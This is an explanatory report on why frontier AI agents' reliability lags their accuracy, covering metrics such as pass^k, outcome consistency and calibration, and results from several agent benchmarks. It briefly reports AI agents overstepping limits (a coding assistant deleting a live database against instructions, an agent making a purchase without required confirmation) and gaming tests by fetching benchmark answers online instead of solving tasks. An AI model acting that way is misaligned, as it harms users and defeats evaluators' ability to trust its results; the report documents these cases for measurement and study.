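# Why capability gains have not brought matching reliability gains in frontier language models

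## What reliability means and how it differs from accuracy

Developers now connect language models to files, browsers and databases so that the models can carry out whole pieces of work. They compare models by accuracy, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that each model completes. Accuracy has risen quickly, but reliability seems to have lagged behind. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found only small improvements in reliability. Whether one accepts their finding depends partly on how one defines reliability.

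*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the same study, begins by describing a reliable coworker as someone who gets right tomorrow what they got right today, keeps working when conditions are poor, admits when they are unsure, and makes mistakes that others can usually repair. In their account, accuracy is about how often failures occur, while reliability is about what those failures are like.

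### Agents, harnesses and runs

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools. It needs software, which engineers call the harness, to turn the model's text into commands, execute them, return the results and decide when to stop. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and how it recovers from failures. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word from horse tack through the test harness of software engineering to the agent harness, which it defines by four conditions: a loop in which the agent acts, an interface to tools, management of the model's context, and control mechanisms. Many papers say "scaffold" instead. Some authors reserve that word for the parts that engineers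 assemble before the model starts, such as its instructions, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition in use and expresses doubt that scaffold and harness can be kept separate in practice.

Any score measures a model and a harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this point, and *InfoOrgBench* (2026) treats nine models in five harnesses as 45 separate systems. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that another might have given different results.

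A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading them. A run (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The grader usually checks the final state and ignores the agent's account of it, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service tasks. The agent gets a written policy and access to the database of an invented shop, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The run succeeds only if the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the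 database, and tells the customer both sums at stake. Every task has exactly one correct final database state, so researchers can repeat a task many times and grade each run the same way.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Running the same tasks repeatedly can reveal differences between agents that accuracy on a single run does not. Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time. Both score about 80% on a single run.

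The older of two relevant measures, pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019) and applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, but at that rate 100 attempts would produce at least one correct program about 39% of the time. Pass@k is a sensible measure for programming because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works.

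An agent handling a customer's refund request gets one attempt, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k runs. The related measure pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k runs. Both equal accuracy at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

To estimate either one, an experimenter runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates are

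pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, are all failures, and the fraction in the second is the chance that they are all successes. Take a task that succeeded in four runs out of five, with k = 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, six contain two successes, so pass^2 for this task is 0.6. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1. Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of counting, gives a biased estimate of pass@k.

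The runs also have to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that apply the formula to the test cases of a single program, treating each test as a separate attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, to express how far repeated runs of the same task end the same way. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

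| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

For agent B, pass^5 is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, and pass@5 is 1 minus the chance of five failures in a row. These values are calculated from the true p, but an experimenter has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. With five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, agent B's consistency score would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because results from a few runs tend to vary less than the true probability implies.

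Which agent is better depends on whether the employer can predict failures or detect them. An employer who can find out which tasks agent A fails can give those tasks to someone else and let A do the rest unsupervised, but running A again on a failed task is useless. Agent B might fail any task, but if there is an easy and trustworthy way to test for success, repeated attempts will get nearly everything done. High outcome consistency is therefore not a merit in itself and has to be considered alongside accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, and, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use.

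Real agents lie somewhere between A and B, so calculations that assume B can be misleading. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs and so passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time. Anthropic adds that by ten runs pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. These figures hold if every task has the same chance of success, but for an agent like A both measures would stay at 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when Yao and colleagues tested it in 2024, had an accuracy of about 61% on their retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if each task always ended the same way. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks almost every time, while its results varied on many others.

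### The same request in other words

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently in each run. Pass^k can therefore fall because the agent acts differently on identical input or because it reacts badly to a change of phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues measure the reaction to phrasing separately, as prompt robustness. They rewrite each instruction several times without changing its meaning, then divide the agent's accuracy on the rewritten versions by its accuracy on the originals, with the result capped at 1. An agent that scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the rewritten versions has a prompt robustness of 0.75. They give the example of a travel agent that correctly books a flight for "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM".

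Because the measure compares two averages, it misses changes that cancel out. An agent that solved one set of tasks under the original wording and a different set of the same size under the new wording would still score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues compute similar ratios for faults in the tools, such as a search service that stops responding, and for changes in the environment, such as a database that returns its columns in a different order. They also measure consistency in the sequence of actions an agent takes and the resources it uses, as well as in its outcomes. A data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both answers are right.

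Other papers use these terms differently. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 and calls the result robustness. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.64, so this ratio is a measure of consistency. A reader who compares "robustness" scores across papers without checking the formulas may be comparing how agents handle repeated runs of the same task with how they handle reworded tasks.

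### Confidence before and after the fact

An agent that fails one task in five does far less damage if it can indicate which one. Researchers test for this by asking the agent to state its confidence on every task as a number between 0 and 1, then comparing that number with the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own work after finishing. Two properties of these scores matter, and the scores can have one and completely lack the other.

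Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. An agent should solve 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the software behind the study, uses ten bins of equal width. Rabanser and colleagues describe a team that lets a code-reviewing agent block any change to which it objects with more than 85% confidence. If the agent's 90% judgements are right 55% of the time, the gap in that bin is 0.35, and dozens of sound changes will be stuck in the queue.

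Discrimination is the extent to which confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. The measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

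Now suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them. All tasks fall into one bin, where average confidence equals the success rate, so the calibration error is 0. Every pair of a success and a failure is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which results to check.

The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean of (c − y)², where c now stands for the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. For the agent that always reports 80%, each success contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each failure contributes 0.8² = 0.64. It succeeds on four tasks in five, so its score is 0.16. The table adds two other agents that are also 80% accurate.

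| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 60% on successes, 50% on failures | 0.42 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 |

The agent in the middle row ranks its tasks perfectly but has the worst Brier score, because the probabilities it assigns are so far off. A supervisor could still use it well by accepting the results in the upper part of the ranking and checking the rest, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest for such agents.

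The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If a task succeeds with probability p and the agent reports c, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when c equals p, but the second remains. An agent that has 80% accuracy and always reports 80% therefore scores 0.16, and it can get a lower score only by telling its successes and failures apart. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher values are better. A Brier score of 0.16 therefore appears as 0.84 in their results.

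Consistency and discrimination are linked. Agent A fails the same tasks each time, so a confidence score based only on the task could in principle separate its successes from its failures perfectly. Agent B has the same chance of success on every task, so its score would have to draw on evidence from the particular run, such as an error message or a failed test.

### Where the demand comes from

These distinctions predate the study of language models. Aviation regulators have long refused to judge an aircraft by its average performance. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, and catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable. A later revision, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour and treats major failure conditions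 separately from hazardous and catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues give the target for catastrophic failures as below one in a billion flight hours. They add that DO-178C, the standard for flight software, requires deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same inputs must produce the same outputs.

Nuclear engineering has similar requirements. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) refers to federal criteria for the design, reliability and testability of a plant's safety systems. A protection system must respond the same way, within tight time limits, whenever conditions require a shutdown. Analysts also model thousands of ways a reactor might fail and assign a probability to each. Engineers in these industries want systems to behave repeatably, and they want to know in advance how those systems can fail.

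Reliability also has a formal definition, which agents do not yet fit. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute, cites it from an international standard: an item is reliable to the extent that it can do what is required of it without failing, over a stated time interval and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues object that nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent, which demands it will meet, or what conditions it will work under. τ-bench illustrates the difficulty of defining failure, since its grader can pass an agent that made the right return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which the shop's policy requires. The nearest counterpart to the time interval is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at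 a given success rate. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their measures as a working substitute and do not claim to have redefined the term.

Measuring reliability separately would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report certainty every time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that current agents are nowhere near that point on realistic tasks. In their essay, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they think the pattern of failures still matters below it. Those figures are a judgement rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic of agents A and B supports the view that the pattern matters at any accuracy short of 100%.

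Rabanser and colleagues also borrow the term "safety" from engineering, using it to mean only how often an agent breaks explicit rules and how much harm those violations cause. They report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs.

Deliberate misbehaviour by a model differs from unreliability. An agent might pursue an aim its user never gave it, and do so on every run, under every wording of the prompt and with well-calibrated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such cases from their study and warn that a high reliability score is no evidence against them. The damage may look the same either way. Their examples of unreliable agents include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an investigator could not tell from the deletion alone whether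 an error or an aim caused it.

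## Two years of agents measured for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues released their study as a preprint in February 2026, with results for 14 models. In the final version, for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they cover 15 models, correct one formula and fix the harness. The team lists the updated scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. In their summary for the conference, they confirm that the main conclusion did not change.

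### Models, tasks and conditions

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues included both cheap, fast models and the companies' strongest ones. They class six as reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Every agent worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and the agent's answer must exactly match a short correct answer. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. People typically get over 90% right. The other benchmark is the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent books, changes and cancels flights for a simulated customer. It originally had 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong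 answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26. Each remaining task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

The agents ran on software from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier Princeton project that evaluates many agents in a uniform way, and attempted each task five times. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. Small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can still change the output. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran on the providers' defaults. This complicates comparisons over time, because four of the seven newest models are reasoning models, compared with two of the eight older ones. Some of the newer agents may vary more because their tokens were chosen more randomly.

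Further runs tested the agents on reworded instructions. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of the instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Another version named Paris, which left the agent less to work out, so rewording can make a task easier as well as harder. In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept using the new style in later messages.

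To test robustness to changes in the environment, the experimenters altered the format of data and tools. For instance, they changed a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and renamed database fields to follow a different convention. To test robustness to faults, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Three quarters of these faults were timeouts, server errors or rate-limit errors.

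Agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with the full record of their work in view. Other methods, such as inspecting the probabilities inside the model, may be better, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that most users of commercial models have no access to those. GPT-4o also read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

### From twelve metrics to one score

Four of the twelve metrics measure consistency. One is outcome consistency, and the others compare the types of action an agent takes on different runs, the order in which it takes them, and how much time, money and computation it uses. Three metrics measure robustness, two measure safety, and three measure predictability, which is Rabanser and colleagues' term for how well an agent's confidence indicates its success. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues explain that they chose the metrics before running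 the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives all twelve for one agent, which solved 60.3% of the tasks. Higher is better throughout.

| Group | Metrics | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome 0.795; types of action 0.857; order of actions 0.754; resources 0.811 | 0.804 |
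| Predictability | Calibration 0.728; discrimination 0.567; Brier-based score 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Robustness | Tool faults 1.000; environment 0.894; rewording 0.872 | 0.922 |
| Safety | Runs without violations 0.949; harm 0.375 | 0.968 |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the mean of three scores, for consistency, robustness and predictability. For consistency, they first average the two action metrics, which gives 0.806 for this agent, and then average that result with outcome and resource consistency. The robustness score is the mean of its three metrics. The predictability score is the Brier-based score alone, since it already reflects both calibration and discrimination. This agent's overall reliability is 0.81, which ranks it tenth of 15.

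Outcome consistency, the property most people would probably think of first, makes up one ninth of the overall score. An agent can score 0.81 overall with an AUROC of 0.567, which is barely better than guessing.

The average excludes the safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average harm per violation. Low-severity harm counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of cases, with an average harm of 0.625, so its safety score was 0.968. Fairly serious violations therefore hardly lower the score as long as they are rare.

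### Trends on the two benchmarks

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's tracker, which combines the two benchmarks, shows accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Some components departed from the overall trend. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability and safety improved more than the other components on τ-bench, while robustness improved more than the others on GAIA. They suspect that reliable behaviour is easier on τ-bench because it is a closed simulation with a small set of permitted actions, whereas agents on GAIA use the open internet. Web pages and search results can change between runs, so some of the inconsistency on GAIA may come from those changes rather than from the agent.

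The final version was a modest test of the preprint's conclusion because it added models released after the first experiments. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were all clearly more accurate than earlier models, but according to Princeton University, their reliability did not improve at nearly the same rate. Reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench, while on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

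### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. In Princeton University's tracker it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. GPT-5.2 scored 0.795 on τ-bench, where each task was run five times. A task loses 0.64 points if one result differs from the other four, and 0.96 if the results split three to two. So between a fifth and a third of the tasks must have had mixed results, while the rest always succeeded or always failed. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the score would average about 0.23. GPT-5.2 is therefore much closer to agent A, which always fails the same tasks, than to agent B, which might fail any of them. Whether its score is "low" depends on the job. An airline could hardly let an agent decide refunds if it might decide a fifth of its cases differently the next day.

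All 15 agents scored higher for repeating their choice of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than for repeating the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this the "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a weakness in planning. In their example, an agent that fills orders sometimes charges the customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes after. Either sequence works if nothing interrupts it, but if the agent charges first and is then interrupted, the customer has paid for something that may not be available. In other tasks the sequence makes no difference, and they accept that an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving these metrics out of the score where such flexibility is welcome.

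Resource use varied most on GAIA. It was also less predictable on harder questions, where the Claude and Gemini models took many more actions than on easy ones.

Outcome consistency had no such simple relation to difficulty. Some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them reliably, and others were less consistent. One might expect consistency to be lowest on questions of medium difficulty, with agents always solving the easy ones and always failing the hard ones.

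Larger models were not clearly more reliable either. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues conjecture that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The least accurate agent in Princeton University's tracker solved 16.7% of the tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.81 of an agent that solved 79.1%.

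Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models had no significant advantage in consistency on τ-bench or in predictability on GAIA.

### Confidence

Calibration improved clearly between generations. Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they then failed, while the confidence of newer models, especially Claude models, matches their actual success rates more closely. Rabanser and colleagues think developers' training methods have reduced overconfidence, but they cannot confirm this because the companies do not publish them.

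Discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated or got worse on GAIA, but it started near chance on τ-bench, while on GAIA it started higher and is still better. On GAIA, most agents could raise their accuracy somewhat by withholding the answers they were least confident about. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did this particularly well. On τ-bench, doing so helped most agents no more than withholding answers at random would. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 benefited, and the gains were small.

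Calibration was also worse on τ-bench, where all agents were severely overconfident. GPT-5.2's Brier-based score there was 0.695. Reporting 50% confidence on every task would have scored higher, at 0.75, so a supervisor would have been better off ignoring the model's confidence ratings.

One result on GAIA is more encouraging. The top agent on *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of Princeton University's tracker, solved 68.5% of the questions, with a calibration score of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.80. At least one agent can therefore predict its failures fairly well on open-ended tasks. Higher accuracy does not guarantee this ability, since the most accurate agent in Princeton's combined table, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of only 0.54.

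Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, whereas the other models were overconfident. The Brier score penalises both errors, which may partly explain why this model's reliability on GAIA stayed the same while its accuracy rose.

Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence is marked as failing and penalized heavily for its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 checked ones. Accuracy was higher on the checked tasks, and predictability improved for almost every agent, mostly because calibration improved. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which is expected because a wrong answer key fails the same correct solution every time.

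### Faults and rewording

Agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but less well with rewording. In Princeton University's combined table, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for tool faults, nine for format changes and only two for rewording, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when tasks were reworded, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom GAIA allows. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, but a web-browsing agent may start with a different search and build each later step on the wrong result.

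Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate real technical failures but struggle when instructions are reworded. This may partly be because the fault test was mild. In their published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in about one case in ten, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls would meet such a fault in roughly a fifth of its runs, whereas rewording affected the whole instruction on every run. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their faults and format changes cover only a few of the disruptions that agents meet in practice. For instance, they did not test a move to a new database structure.

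### Broken rules

On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked whether agents had changed bookings without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped the identity check, leaked other customers' data or let a customer talk them out of a policy. Newer models broke these rules much less often, but charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation for all models.

Rabanser and colleagues say that most violations were of low to moderate severity. Princeton University's GPT-5.2 entry had a higher average harm of 0.625, between medium and high. But its violation rate was 5.1% over 26 tasks run five times each, so only six or seven runs had violations, and judging one of them differently could change the harm score noticeably.

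Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests of this kind could have exposed the weaknesses behind several public failures before release. A New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, and it gave different wrong answers when ten journalists asked it the same question. Measuring outcome consistency would have revealed the variation. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's own safeguards required. A check for rule violations should catch this kind of error. The argument is plausible, but they matched the tests to the failures afterward, using reports of what had gone wrong. It is less clear whether a developer would have chosen the right tests in advance.

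### Corrections in the final version

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency did not work as intended, because it gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. It divided the estimated variance of a task's outcomes by p(1 − p), the variance implied by the task's success rate p, and subtracted the ratio from 1. For a task that succeeded in four of five runs, the estimate was 0.2 and the divisor 0.16, so the result was −0.25, which the software raised to zero. A task that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times, and the average score was just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

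Princeton University attributes the error to the estimation method, which inflates the variance of a small sample. The corrected version uses the variance observed in the runs. That change alone would have left the score at zero, because the observed variance of such a task is exactly p(1 − p). The correction works because the new formula also divides by 0.25 instead of p(1 − p). The task with four successes now scores 0.36. Four readers had independently noticed the mistake.

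The February essay's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency came from the old formula and no longer holds. The change in formula affects overall reliability much less, because outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of it. For GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, the old formula would have lowered the overall score by about 0.01 at most.

The repairs to the harness affected GAIA, where three flaws helped agents find the answers. The harness passed the agent only the question, but the agent could open the file it came from, which also contained the solution. The paths of attached documents included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which benchmark it was working on. Copies of GAIA are also available online, so an agent with a browser could look up the solutions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had already reported agents that searched for a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models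 and data, instead of solving the task. Princeton University found many cases of agents going straight to a known copy. The new harness removes the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocks common sites that host copies.

The team also repaired faults that had held agents back. One missing component had made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Failing a task every time lowers an agent's accuracy score but raises its consistency score. An agent with access to the answers can look both accurate and consistent if it finds them on every run, but inconsistent if it finds them only sometimes. It is therefore hard to tell in which direction these defects shifted the preprint's GAIA results, and the tracker's notes include no separate estimate of their effect.

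### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what agents do at work, and a single harness for each. Their group's *HAL* site at Princeton University reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the group's own harness, though corrections to the grading accounted for some of the gain. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Until then, their scores describe models in fairly simple harnesses.

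Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation, so the results may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which can also be inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that their method is only one way to separate reliability from accuracy.

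In the essay, Rabanser and colleagues add that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly in absolute terms. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

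## Repeated-run results on newer benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability on two benchmarks, one of which had only 26 usable tasks. Other groups have since run agents repeatedly on larger and more varied sets of tasks. On two of these newer benchmarks, even the most accurate agent solves about a quarter of the tasks on some runs but not others, but the strongest models get nearly the same result every time on two more.

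Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share of tasks that an agent solves on some runs and fails on others. This share indicates inconsistency, but it tends to grow with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for a different result.

### Wide gaps on errands and Mac tasks

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant, answering a clinic or checking freight charges. They started from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share, grouped similar ones, and had developers build a task around each chosen scenario. The agent works in a workspace containing an invented user's files, with a median of 188 files per workspace: emails, calendars, receipts, saved web pages and much outdated material. Twelve models were tested in five harnesses at three levels of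 reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Each combination of model, harness and effort level attempted every task three times. One model could not run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness pairings and 53,100 runs.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had the highest accuracy, at 62.5%. It solved 75.1% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts and 48.8% in all three.

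*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of similar size on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. One task is to create a calendar and add three events to it. The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that gives the model a command line, scripting and a library of ready-made skills. The agent's accuracy was 73.7%, but it passed all four attempts on only 58.6% of the tasks.

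| Agent | Accuracy | Solved every time | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, mean of 59 pairings (3 runs) | 44.4% | 28.2% | 33.0% | 38.8% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra (3 runs) | 62.5% | 48.8% | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw (4 runs) | 73.7% | 58.6% | 26.6% | 14.8% |
| MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw (4 runs) | 60.7% | 38.5% | 44.3% | 17.2% |

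These agents are still very different from agent B, which has the same chance of success on every task. Such an agent with Astra's accuracy would solve only 24% of the tasks three times in a row.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solve more than four fifths of the Mac tasks at least once, but Opus 4.6's pass^4 score is 20 points higher. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two models can do much the same work and that Opus 4.6 does it far more consistently. The harness also affects the results. When Opus 4.6 had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, its accuracy fell to 39.2%. The share of tasks it solved in some runs but not others also fell, to about 20%, because it now failed more than half of the tasks every time.

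On ShellBench, the total score barely reflects this variation. Koc and colleagues computed each pairing's accuracy on each of the three attempts, and the standard deviation of the three results was typically two percentage points. For Astra in a harness called Hermes, it was 0.3 points. Yet Astra's accuracy was 64.7% and its pass^3 was only 51.3%, so many individual results must have changed between attempts, with the changes cancelling out in the total. A developer who reran the benchmark and got the same score could easily conclude that the agent had behaved the same way both times.

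The more accurate models on ShellBench are also more consistent, in that their pass^3 is a larger share of their accuracy. The four most accurate models all keep roughly three quarters of their accuracy over three runs, and none of the other eight keeps more than 63%. The drop in percentage points does not show this difference. Astra loses 13.7 points and keeps 78% of its accuracy, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solves only 21.1% of the tasks on a single run, loses 13.6 points and keeps 36%. Rabanser and colleagues saw no such clear advantage for larger models, perhaps partly because their measure also rewards consistent failure.

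### What counts as a failure, and what counts as a repeat

Much of the failure on ShellBench comes from strict grading. On 90 of the 100 tasks, a language model grades the work against 5 to 13 criteria, and missing one fails the whole attempt.

In one task, a user wants a single restaurant for dinner that evening and asks for a short note naming the choice, the near-misses and the exact files that settled budget and timing. A saved web page lists one candidate, Marlowe Bistro, as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it. Another restaurant has two branches, and the reservation is at the more distant one. The agent picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed. Another 331 met every criterion except the one on naming sources, and they received the same failing grade as an attempt that sent the guests to a closed restaurant.

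The user asked for the files, so the grade is defensible, but "failed" covers very different outcomes. The harness also influenced this omission. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model that nearly matches Astra on ShellBench, failed only on source naming in eight of nine attempts in Codex (OpenAI's coding harness, not the 2021 model of that name) and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

Koc and colleagues rescored the attempts without the criteria on sources and outdated information. Astra's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, doubled from 18.8% to 38.4%. They report the new scores only for single attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gap between one success and three would remain. The gap might shrink considerably if agents cite their sources on some runs but not others.

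Dropping strict criteria altogether would hide failures that users care about. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every criterion for correct work, about one in ten still broke a safety criterion. In the clinic task, for example, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment but must not reveal it in the reply. On a freight task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. But some of the safety criteria test completeness. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails.

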